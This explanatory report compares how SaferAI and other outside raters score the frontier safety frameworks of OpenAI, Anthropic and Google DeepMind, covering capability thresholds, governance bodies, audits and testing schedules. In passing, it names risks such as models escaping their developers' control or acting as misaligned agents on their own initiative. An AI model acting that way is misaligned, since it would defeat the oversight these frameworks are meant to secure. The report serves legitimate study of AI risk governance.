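# How outside ratings rank OpenAI's safety framework against Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's

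## The three safety frameworks and the groups that rate them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out cyberattacks on infrastructure, or escapes the control of the people who run it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit that month, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and by the end of 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

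Several outside groups now score these policies or the companies behind them. They mostly rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, with Google DeepMind close to or behind OpenAI.

### How a framework works

A safety framework's central promise is that the developer will have specified protections in place once a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning an ability that would make the model dangerous. The developer tests its models during training and before release, and holds back any model that crosses a threshold before the protections are ready. The two main kinds of protection are security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who obtains them run it) and limits on what users can get the model to do.

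OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 is an example of how its framework works. The framework sets two thresholds for each area of danger. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing risks, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it opens up a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then apply safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

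On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by monitoring all use of Astra with tools, including internal use, and requiring its strictest security for any computing work involving the model. Much of that work stayed paused until it could meet the new standard. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

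In this sequence OpenAI ran the evaluations, judged the results and chose the safeguards. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves the company to judge how much risk may remain. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter design, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer first states its risk tolerance, which is the largest risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. The thresholds and safeguards should then follow from that figure, with a margin for abilities that appear unexpectedly. Without a stated tolerance, a company still decides implicitly how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders will find it hard to notice if the company later accepts more.

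The leading frameworks are similar on paper. METR sorted the contents of all twelve frameworks into nine common elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development and rules for updating the policy. Six frameworks contain all nine, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This checklist is too coarse to distinguish the three companies, so raters who want to rank them have to look at how exact each promise is, who inside the company can enforce it, and whether the company has kept it.

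### The three documents

OpenAI calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework. It described the beta version of December 2023 as a "living document" and replaced it in April 2025 with version 2, which narrowed the risks that OpenAI formally tracks. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews test results and safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI is revising the framework again, and wrote in August 2026 that it would "evolve" it to cover all of training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, lists safety cases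 among the company's new processes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that early versions matched levels of capability to packages of protections called AI Safety Levels, and that Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the next package in place in time. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), has a new structure that separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Much of the detail is now in two other kinds of document. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and Risk Reports give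 its assessment of the danger its models pose.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. To set them, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum set of abilities it would need for each. In METR's late-2025 comparison, the FSF was the only one of the three frameworks to cover harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 (April 2026) added another class of threshold in some areas and a section on governance. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall but found the governance section thin, and noted that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement.

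The table gives every version the three companies have listed. Anthropic's dates come from the changelog in its policy, and Google DeepMind's come from its web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Period | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Anthropic: RSP | Google DeepMind: FSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Beta (18 December) | 1.0 (19 September) | – |
| 2024 | – | 2.0 (15 October) | 1.0 (17 May) |
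| 2025 | 2 (15 April) | 2.1 (31 March), 2.2 (14 May) | 2.0 (4 February), 3.0 (22 September) |
| January to June 2026 | – | 3.0 (24 February), 3.1 (2 April), 3.2 (29 April), 3.3 (26 May) | 3.1 (17 April) |
| From July 2026 | Revision announced (18 August); version 2 still in use on 1 September | 3.4 (8 July) | 3.1 still the newest in July |

At the end of 2025, a rater would have scored Anthropic's RSP 2.2, Google DeepMind's FSF 3.0 and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. By the following summer, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both replaced those versions, while OpenAI was still using the same one. A score from 2025 may therefore be out of date for Anthropic and Google DeepMind but still apply to OpenAI.

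### What the law requires of frameworks

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. According to GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, two legal regimes now build on them and a third, New York's RAISE Act, draws on them.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and it must cover models used only internally. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The vaguer the framework, the harder a violation will be to prove. A statement that a company "may consider" a pause, for example, gives a court very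 little to enforce. Ratings of how specific a company's promises are have no legal force, but they are directly relevant to whether the framework can be enforced.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. The framework must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above the level the model has already reached.

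The document that raters score may not be the one that regulators read. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices line up with the Californian law and the European Code. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and addresses SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance documents. A low score for the Preparedness Framework or the RSP is therefore evidence about the company's voluntary promises, not evidence that it is breaking the law.

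### Who the raters are

Many organisations have studied the frameworks without grading them. METR, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) have described what the documents have in common. The groups that do give scores assess different things.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published its first ratings of AI companies in October 2024 and has based its scores on the text of their frameworks since 2025. Stelling, Murray and their co-authors did their work there, using an in-house set of 65 weighted criteria that they derived from a risk management framework by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the paper, and others. SaferAI says it publishes scores because one company's promise makes it harder for rivals to call the same promise impractical, and because a public score gives each company a reason to care about its gaps. Regulators, investors and campaigners can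 also use the results. Outsiders can check a score against the quoted passage it rests on, but the authors acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what a company actually does.

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, rates companies' safety practice as a whole in its AI Safety Index, with the framework as only one part. The edition that Stelling and colleagues describe had 33 indicators in six areas. The institute campaigns openly to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, and in March 2023 it organised the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Much of its money came from a very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, was also an early investor in Anthropic, which the index grades. The institute chooses the indicators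 and gathers the evidence, but a panel of outside experts gives the grades, which somewhat limits the influence of these interests on the result.

AI Lab Watch, a project by a single researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, also scored companies' practice as a whole. He set out what he thought AI companies should do to prevent extreme risks and recorded how far each did it. He also read the frameworks closely, and in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* he complained that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance and so commit OpenAI to little. This is close to SaferAI's concern with vague wording. Because one person made all the judgements, they are likely to be consistent across companies, but they also depend on his view of what matters.

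Academic researchers have studied narrower questions. Some check what each company has done to keep a single set of promises, such as those that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Such a study can provide firm evidence of follow-through, but only on those promises, and a company with a weak safety framework can still do well on it.

### Three scales

SaferAI's 2024 ratings run from 0 to 5. Its later ratings are percentages, as are AI Lab Watch's. The Future of Life Institute gives US-style letter grades, which it converts to numbers and averages. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A− 3.7, and so on down to 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F.

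SaferAI's percentages can't be converted into the index's letter grades, because the two ratings measure different things. A SaferAI score of 33% would mean that a company's framework earned a third of the available points on criteria adapted from industries with decades of practice in managing risk. A C on the index is a panel's opinion of how well a company performs across all six areas, several of which have little to do with the text of its framework. The result also depends on the method of conversion. A third of the way up the index's 4.3-point scale is about 1.4, close to a D+, but 33% is an F by the usual marking rules of American schools. In the other direction, a C is 2.0 out of 4.3, or 47% of the scale.

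Even percentage scores from AI Lab Watch and SaferAI are hard to compare, because the two groups award points for different things. Raters' rankings of the companies are easier to compare across scales, provided that the ratings date from about the same time and are based on the same versions of the frameworks.

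## SaferAI's ratings from 2024 to 2026

SaferAI ranked Anthropic first in October 2024 and in both of its 2025 editions. OpenAI was well behind in 2024, but in 2025 it came within two points of Anthropic and finished far ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI changed what it scored between the two years, so part of that movement may come from the method.

### The first ratings, October 2024

In the first edition, SaferAI looked at how six companies searched their own models for flaws, modelled possible threats and reduced risk, and gave each company an overall score from 0 to 5. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI called OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and the French company Mistral AI "very weak". Elon Musk's xAI scored 0 because it had published almost nothing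 about risk management.

Chow's article gives no figures for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but later coverage allows rough estimates. TIME reported in July 2025 that Meta had scored 14% in the first round, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) put Google DeepMind's score at twice Meta's. That would be about 28%, or 1.4 on the original scale. According to TIME, OpenAI overtook Google for second place in 2025, so OpenAI's 2024 score was probably between 14% and 28%. Anthropic's 2.2 converts to 44%, well above both.

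Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that the ratings were meant to fill a gap until governments assessed the companies. SaferAI's main funders at the time were the nonprofit Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, which SaferAI ranked first. Tallinn's investment is a good reason to check SaferAI's reasoning, and since 2025 it has published enough of that reasoning for outsiders to do so.

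### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's 65 criteria rest on the risk management framework that Campos and colleagues published in 2025, which combines established practice in other high-risk industries with newer practice at AI companies. It has four parts, and SaferAI uses them as the four dimensions of its rating:

- **Risk identification:** the company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones and models how each could lead to harm.
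- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** the company sets a risk tolerance and turns it into measurable thresholds.
- **Risk treatment:** the company secures its models against theft, guards against misuse, gathers positive evidence of safety where those protections are not enough, and checks that its measures keep working.
- **Risk governance:** the company lays down who makes decisions, who checks them and what it will tell the public.

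A company needs two kinds of measurement to turn its risk tolerance into thresholds. A key risk indicator (KRI), such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, measures how dangerous the model is. A key control indicator (KCI), such as the share of attempted misuse that a filter blocks, measures how well a safeguard works. The company decides in advance which KCI level the safeguard must reach if a model reaches a certain KRI level. It should use risk modelling to show why that KCI level would keep the remaining risk below the tolerance. If the company cannot get the safeguard to that level, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

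Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for making these decisions early. Aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but some harms from AI could be irreversible. Dangerous abilities may also appear before anyone has built safeguards against them.

Each criterion has a checklist. The one for risk tolerance, for example, requires the company to state clearly how much risk it accepts in each area of danger. The company can give a figure, such as deaths for biological risks or economic damage for cyberattacks, or describe a scenario. The researchers compare the framework with the checklist and choose one of seven scores.

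| Score | How the framework deals with the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some signs of planning, but little detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks distinguishing a brief mention from no mention requires more precision than distinguishing between two middling answers.

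A company that writes "we may consider" an action gets a lower score than one that writes "we will". Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should let regulators and the public examine a company's plans before a danger appears, and that discretionary wording makes this harder. Some criteria offer alternative ways to earn credit. For example, a company that has outside experts rigorously evaluate its models can get full marks without an equally rigorous evaluation of its own.

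SaferAI weights the criteria by how much it thinks each matters for managing risk, then gives the four dimensions equal weight. For example, OpenAI's dimension scores of 32%, 28%, 38% and 35% average 33%. The equal weighting affects the ranking because a good description of committees and audits counts as much as a good description of safeguards.

For the December 2025 edition, one researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency across companies, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Rating twelve companies on 65 criteria produced 780 scores. For each score, the paper gives the relevant quotations, the reasoning and suggested improvements, totaling more than 100,000 words. The reviewers all co-wrote the paper, so they were more likely to catch individual slips than assumptions the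 whole team shared.

SaferAI's scores do not measure legal compliance. Stelling and colleagues note only that their criteria resemble some provisions of the EU's Code of Practice, and suggest that future work could align the two. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) described a closer connection, in which SaferAI scored developers against texts such as the Code.

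### The two editions of 2025

SaferAI published the second edition of its ratings on 17 July 2025, the same day as the Future of Life Institute's second index. The third appeared that December in the paper by Stelling and colleagues. The table shows the three companies' scores in each edition, with the 2024 scores converted to percentages.

| Edition | What SaferAI scored | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
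|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | All public documents | 44% | Probably 14–28% | About 28% |
| July 2025 | Safety frameworks only | 35% | 33% | 20% |
| December 2025 | Safety frameworks only | 34% | 33% | 20% |

In July, Meta came between OpenAI and Google DeepMind with 22%, and xAI scored 18%. SaferAI rated no company better than "weak".

Campos told TIME that Anthropic fell partly because it had changed its Responsible Scaling Policy days before releasing its Claude 4 models. Anthropic had removed its commitments on insider threats by the time it released models powerful enough to trigger them. Campos called this "very bad process". Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's request for comment.

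Campos said Google DeepMind scored poorly, despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contain few solid commitments. He also criticised the company for releasing its Gemini 2.5 model without sharing safety information. A spokesperson replied that the SaferAI and Future of Life Institute reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". This is true of SaferAI's method, which now covers only the framework, but it does not address Campos's point about commitments. TIME quoted no response from OpenAI.

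In December, Stelling and colleagues widened the comparison to twelve companies. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, followed by Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA each scored 16%, and three smaller developers (Magic, Naver and Cohere) scored between 8% and 11%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. This makes G42's third place harder to trust, but it doesn't affect the order of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

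SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed, and it used 65 criteria in both 2025 editions, so the July and December scores are reasonably comparable. None of the five companies in the July results moved by more than two points. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September. SaferAI says it rescored the relevant criteria whenever a company updated its framework during the assessment, but Google DeepMind's overall score was still 20% in December.

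### The peer ceiling

One objection to these low scores is that SaferAI is holding a young industry to a standard that aviation and nuclear power took decades to reach. Stelling and colleagues accept that their criteria are aspirational and that low scores may be natural at this stage. They use the criteria anyway because regulators, investors and the public may expect AI companies to provide the same assurance as other high-risk industries.

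SaferAI also calculates what a company could score, under the normal weights, by matching the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 54%, which is three times the median. It is 20 percentage points above Anthropic's score, 21 above OpenAI's and 34 above Google DeepMind's.

The ceiling is 75% for risk governance, 54% for risk treatment, 47% for risk identification and 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. The authors suggest that companies can borrow governance arrangements from other industries, while some methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still be in development. If so, low marks for governance are harder to excuse than low marks for analysis.

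The peer ceiling of 54% takes the best of the twelve frameworks' scores on each criterion. It is fairly good evidence against a company's claim that a particular promise is impossible to make, because a competitor has already made it. It is weaker evidence that one company could keep all these promises at once, or at a reasonable cost. The figure is also probably a little too high, because taking the best scores tends to select those where the researchers were generous. Even 54% leaves almost half the points missing, so many of the practices SaferAI looks for are absent or underdeveloped in all twelve frameworks.

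### Why the 2024 and 2025 scores are not comparable

In 2024 SaferAI counted all of a company's public documents, including research papers and system cards (reports on the testing of a particular model). Since 2025 it has counted only the safety framework. The paper by SaferAI's own researchers shows this change in scope, although Semafor described the 2024 round as "the same analysis" applied to earlier frameworks.

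Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. First, a framework formally commits a company to continuing a practice, while a system card or paper may record something it did once. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended searches for unknown risks in 2022, but if its framework does not mention them, an outsider cannot tell whether they continue. Second, companies publish very different amounts, so counting everything could favour the largest companies. Third, system cards vary in depth even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

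These reasons are sensible, but the change affected companies differently. It would lower the score of a company with a lot of published research and a loosely worded framework, which fits Google DeepMind's fall from about 28% to 20%. It could have helped OpenAI too, though OpenAI's rise also followed the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework.

SaferAI also made its criteria more detailed between the editions, which the researchers told TIME accounted for some of the differences in scores. All three companies had also replaced the frameworks they had in October 2024. Readers therefore cannot tell from the overall scores alone how much of any company's rise or fall came from its own decisions. Separating the effects would require scoring the old frameworks on the new criteria.

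### The limits the authors admit

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI scores promises, not conduct, so a company with careful internal practices and a thin document may score too low, and one that breaks detailed promises may score too high. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a system card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. Companies may worry that detailed promises expose them to legal liability, but Stelling and colleagues see that exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. This is a good defence of the scores as ratings of documents, but it doesn't support the further claim that OpenAI manages risk better than Google DeepMind.

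Even as ratings of documents, the scores show only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can earn a high score for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. It can also promise an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. The rating method includes no remedy for this, because judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

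Scoring also involves judgement, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. The review process and published reasoning are meant to address this, and the reasoning lets readers substitute their own scores. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. OpenAI would need three such changes to catch up with Anthropic, while Google DeepMind would need about 34, more than half of all the criteria, to catch up with OpenAI. The real weights are unequal, so the exact numbers would differ, but Anthropic and OpenAI would still be effectively level on SaferAI's scale, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind would still be much too large to result from a few debatable scores.

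### The July 2026 update

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists SaferAI's ratings as last updated in July 2026, but does not report the new scores or which framework versions they cover. By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had replaced the frameworks that SaferAI scored in December 2025, while OpenAI's 33% still applied to its current framework.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could lose points under SaferAI's criteria. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised it for retreating from Anthropic's pause commitments, and SaferAI gives conditional promises lower marks than firm ones. It is also harder to decide which documents to count, because much of the policy's detail is now in the roadmaps and risk reports. In 2025 SaferAI left out Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework because the Responsible Scaling Policy was more comprehensive.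 If it also leaves out the roadmaps and risk reports, Anthropic will get no credit for the material it has moved there. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework creates a similar problem, and the gap between the two companies is small enough that SaferAI's choice of documents could decide which one comes first.

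## Which SaferAI criteria separate OpenAI from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The three companies' SaferAI scores differ most on governance. OpenAI scores well above Google DeepMind there but well below Anthropic, which keeps OpenAI out of first place overall. The table shows the December 2025 scores from Stelling and colleagues on the four equally weighted dimensions.

| Dimension | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
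|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 26% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 21% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 38% | 41% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 35% | 49% | 12% |
| Overall | 33% | 34% | 20% |

OpenAI has the highest score of the twelve rated companies on both risk identification and risk analysis. It leads Anthropic by a combined 13 points on those two dimensions, but trails by 3 on risk treatment and 14 on risk governance. SaferAI averages the four dimensions, so OpenAI's overall score is 1 point below Anthropic's.

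OpenAI would rank first if governance had modestly less weight. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points on governance, while OpenAI leads by an average of 3.3 points on the other three dimensions. If governance has a weight of *g* and the other three share the rest equally, the companies tie when 3.3 × (1 − *g*) = 14 × *g*, or when *g* is about 19%. SaferAI weights all four dimensions equally, so governance gets 25%. Equal weights are a natural default, but someone who thought committees and audits mattered less than safeguards could reasonably choose 15%, which would put OpenAI first.

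OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind on all four dimensions, so no weighting of them would put Google DeepMind ahead. OpenAI's lead is 23 points on governance, almost half of the combined lead, and 10, 7 and 11 points on the other three. Across those three, OpenAI leads by an average of 9 points.

Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI on 20 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, lower on 17, and the same on 28. OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind on 32 criteria and lower on 11.

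### Governance

SaferAI divides governance into six groups of criteria.

| Group | Weight within governance | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 28% | 44% | 13% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 48% | 39% | 14% |
| Audit | 20% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 20% | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Culture | 10% | 20% | 63% | 12% |
| Transparency | 5% | 53% | 72% | 28% |

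After weighting, Anthropic scores about 5 points higher than OpenAI on audit and about 4 points higher on both culture and decision-making, while OpenAI scores about 2 points higher on advice and challenge.

OpenAI's best governance scores are for two bodies, one inside management and one on its board. The first, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), earns OpenAI 90% on the criterion for a committee that advises management. That score is only for having an advisory group with a clearly defined job. OpenAI's framework also lets leaders make decisions "without the SAG's participation", but SaferAI deals with that clause under a separate criterion, on whether anyone can challenge management's decisions, where OpenAI gets 50%. If the clause also cut the SAG score to 50%, OpenAI's overall score would fall by about 0.3 points.

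OpenAI also scores 90% for the second body, the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can demand reports and can review and, where necessary, reverse leadership's decisions. Anthropic scores 25% on this criterion because its board approves the RSP and receives reports on capabilities and safeguards, but has no committee dedicated to risk.

Anthropic makes up the difference with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that it consults on policy changes and tells about deployment decisions before going ahead. SaferAI gives Anthropic 75% for this and OpenAI 0%, because OpenAI's framework describes no equivalent. The two oversight criteria have equal weight, so Anthropic scores slightly higher on oversight, 50% to OpenAI's 45%.

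That order is debatable. OpenAI's committee has a written power to overturn a decision, while the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote about the Trust say only that it receives information and can comment. OpenAI's arrangement, as written, looks stronger for stopping a dangerous release. Anthropic scores higher because SaferAI gives as much credit for having a second body as for having a powerful first one.

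Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees how the company carries out the RSP and approves relevant decisions to train or deploy models. SaferAI gives Anthropic 75% on its criterion for an executive risk officer, and gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind 0%. That role is meant for someone who makes sure the risk process works but does not own the risks, and an executive who approves deployments arguably does own them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the officer's position is unclear, but they also give Anthropic 50% for the same post under the criterion for risk owners, where OpenAI gets 10%. Anthropic thus gets credit for two roles from one post, although under SaferAI's criteria the roles should be separate. The two scores add about 1.4 points to Anthropic's overall total, which is more than its lead over OpenAI.

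SaferAI's audit criterion covers risks, safeguards and adherence to the framework, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits to outside review of all three. Anthropic gets 75% for committing to an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether it followed its procedures. OpenAI gets 50% for requiring outside checks of its security controls and outside stress tests of its safeguards, but it does not promise to have anyone check whether it has followed its framework. OpenAI's reviews would therefore be better than Anthropic's at catching a safeguard that doesn't work, but worse at catching a broken promise.

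Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a real internal audit function, but Anthropic gets 25% for internal compliance reviews and for expecting independent checks of its security programme, while OpenAI gets 0%. Audit as a whole adds about 1.25 points to Anthropic's overall score relative to OpenAI's, again more than the entire gap between their overall scores.

The widest difference on culture is in protections for employees who raise concerns. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of the RSP anonymously and promises a policy to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. SaferAI gives it 90%. OpenAI gets 25% because it mentions a whistleblower policy but makes no promise about retaliation. These concrete differences could matter to an employee. The other culture scores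 are less informative. Anthropic's 50% for risk culture, for example, is based largely on mandatory information security training, which is little evidence of how its staff treat risk.

OpenAI also scores 10% for sharing information with governments and other companies, because it mentions working with them but doesn't specify what it would share. Anthropic scores 90%, partly for promising to notify the US government if a model needs stronger protections than ASL-2, the second of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The 80-point difference adds only about 0.3 points to Anthropic's overall lead, because SaferAI gives transparency little weight.

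Some of these gaps may now be smaller if OpenAI's other documents are counted. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published after SaferAI's December assessment, has sections on who is responsible for managing risk, how OpenAI responds to serious safety incidents and reports them externally, and how it uses outside experts. The Preparedness Framework has low scores in these areas, with 25% for incident procedures and 10% each for risk owners and information sharing. But if SaferAI leaves the newer document out, as it did Anthropic's equivalent, OpenAI's scores will not change.

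### Google DeepMind's unnamed governance bodies

Google DeepMind's governance score of 12% is partly due to a change in its framework's wording. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could review the company's responses to dangerous capabilities. Version 3.0 refers instead to an "appropriate governance function" and "appropriate corporate governance bodies". SaferAI gives the new wording 10% for an advisory committee and 10% for oversight outside the board.

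The older version of Google DeepMind's framework scored much higher on two governance criteria, with 90% for an advisory committee and 50% for oversight outside the board. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists these July 2025 scores. It does not name SaferAI as the scorer, but it uses the same criteria and weights, so the scores almost certainly come from SaferAI's July edition. Returning to those two scores would raise Google DeepMind's overall rating by about 1.7 points.

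The new wording makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible, which is what SaferAI sets out to measure, but it doesn't show that Google DeepMind has abolished the councils. Stelling and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent here, since their summary of Google DeepMind still lists the three councils as a strength.

Even with both scores restored, Google DeepMind would be far behind OpenAI. It gets 0% for risk owners, incident procedures, a board risk committee and protecting employees who speak up. It gets 50% for explaining how it decides whether a model can go ahead, while OpenAI and Anthropic each get 75%. Version 3.1 of the FSF has since added a section on governance, so Google DeepMind's 12% for governance is probably the most outdated score in the comparison.

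### Testing models and checking safeguards

Anthropic's 3-point lead on risk treatment comes from testing and monitoring, where it scores 51% to OpenAI's 39%. OpenAI scores slightly higher on the safeguards themselves, 37% to 32%.

One criterion accounts for most of the difference in monitoring. SaferAI asks whether a company commits to repeating its capability tests at set intervals of time and training compute, because a model can become more dangerous as it grows or as people find better ways to use it. Anthropic's RSP 2.2 calls for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), or after six months of improvements since initial training. Anthropic scores 100% on this criterion and OpenAI scores 0%. Google DeepMind scores 10% because it promises only regular testing.

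The 100-point difference changes the overall rating by 1.25 points. If OpenAI had adopted Anthropic's schedule and changed nothing else, it would have ranked first by a fraction of a point.

OpenAI's 0% is probably a little harsh. SaferAI reserves 0% for subjects that a framework does not mention, and METR includes OpenAI among nine companies whose policies address how often to run evaluations. However, METR only checks whether the subject appears, while SaferAI objects that readers cannot tell how often OpenAI tests its models during development or after release. A score of 10% or 25% would fit both findings.

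Anthropic's 100% is also open to question. The criterion requires a company to justify the interval it chooses, and SaferAI cites no such justification in its published reasoning. Anthropic had doubled its interval from three months to six.

OpenAI does better on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do. A dangerous model can look safe if testers try less hard than an attacker would. SaferAI gives OpenAI 90%, the highest score of the twelve, for describing several methods in detail. Anthropic gets 75% for promising to test models without their safety training and to match the resources of realistic attackers, though it doesn't say how much compute it would use. Google DeepMind gets 50%.

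Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI on whether outsiders repeat the company's tests. It gets 50% to OpenAI's 25% on both criteria, one for tests of capabilities and one for tests of safeguards. This gap is hard to justify from SaferAI's own explanation. Anthropic promises to publish material about its evaluations and ask experts for input, but Stelling and colleagues note that it does not require anyone to reproduce the results. OpenAI says it will work with outside parties to test safeguards when it considers this necessary and good testing is available. That promise has large loopholes, but it is closer to meeting the criteria.

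The leading companies score alike on safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both get 40% for security, and all three get 40% for protections against misuse. OpenAI describes its security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. Anthropic describes its measures in detail for its ASL-2 standard but gives only broad outcomes for ASL-3, the stricter standard that its newest models already required.

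OpenAI's small advantage here comes from assurance processes, SaferAI's term for ways to show that a model won't cause harm on its own initiative. OpenAI scores 30%, Google DeepMind 22% and Anthropic 14%. OpenAI lists five conditions that could justify confidence in a model, such as the model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. SaferAI gives this list 50% twice, once under risk analysis as a set of targets and again under assurance processes as evidence that OpenAI could meet its targets. The first score is reasonable, but the second is generous because Stelling and colleagues describe the conditions as goals for behaviour, which aren't evidence that OpenAI can achieve them.

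### Risk tolerance, thresholds and pauses

OpenAI leads Anthropic by 7 points on risk analysis, and about 3 of those come from stating more clearly what harm it wants to prevent. SaferAI gives OpenAI 50% for defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gets 25% because it promises to keep risks below "acceptable levels" without saying what is acceptable. Google DeepMind gets 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm", and sets no acceptance criteria for misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend).

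OpenAI's definition is an advantage because an outsider can tell roughly what kind of event it covers. But a risk tolerance also needs a probability, and none of the three companies says what probability of such an event it would accept.

The three companies have opposite strengths when they explain how good their protections must be. For misuse, OpenAI gets 75% for setting out three targets:

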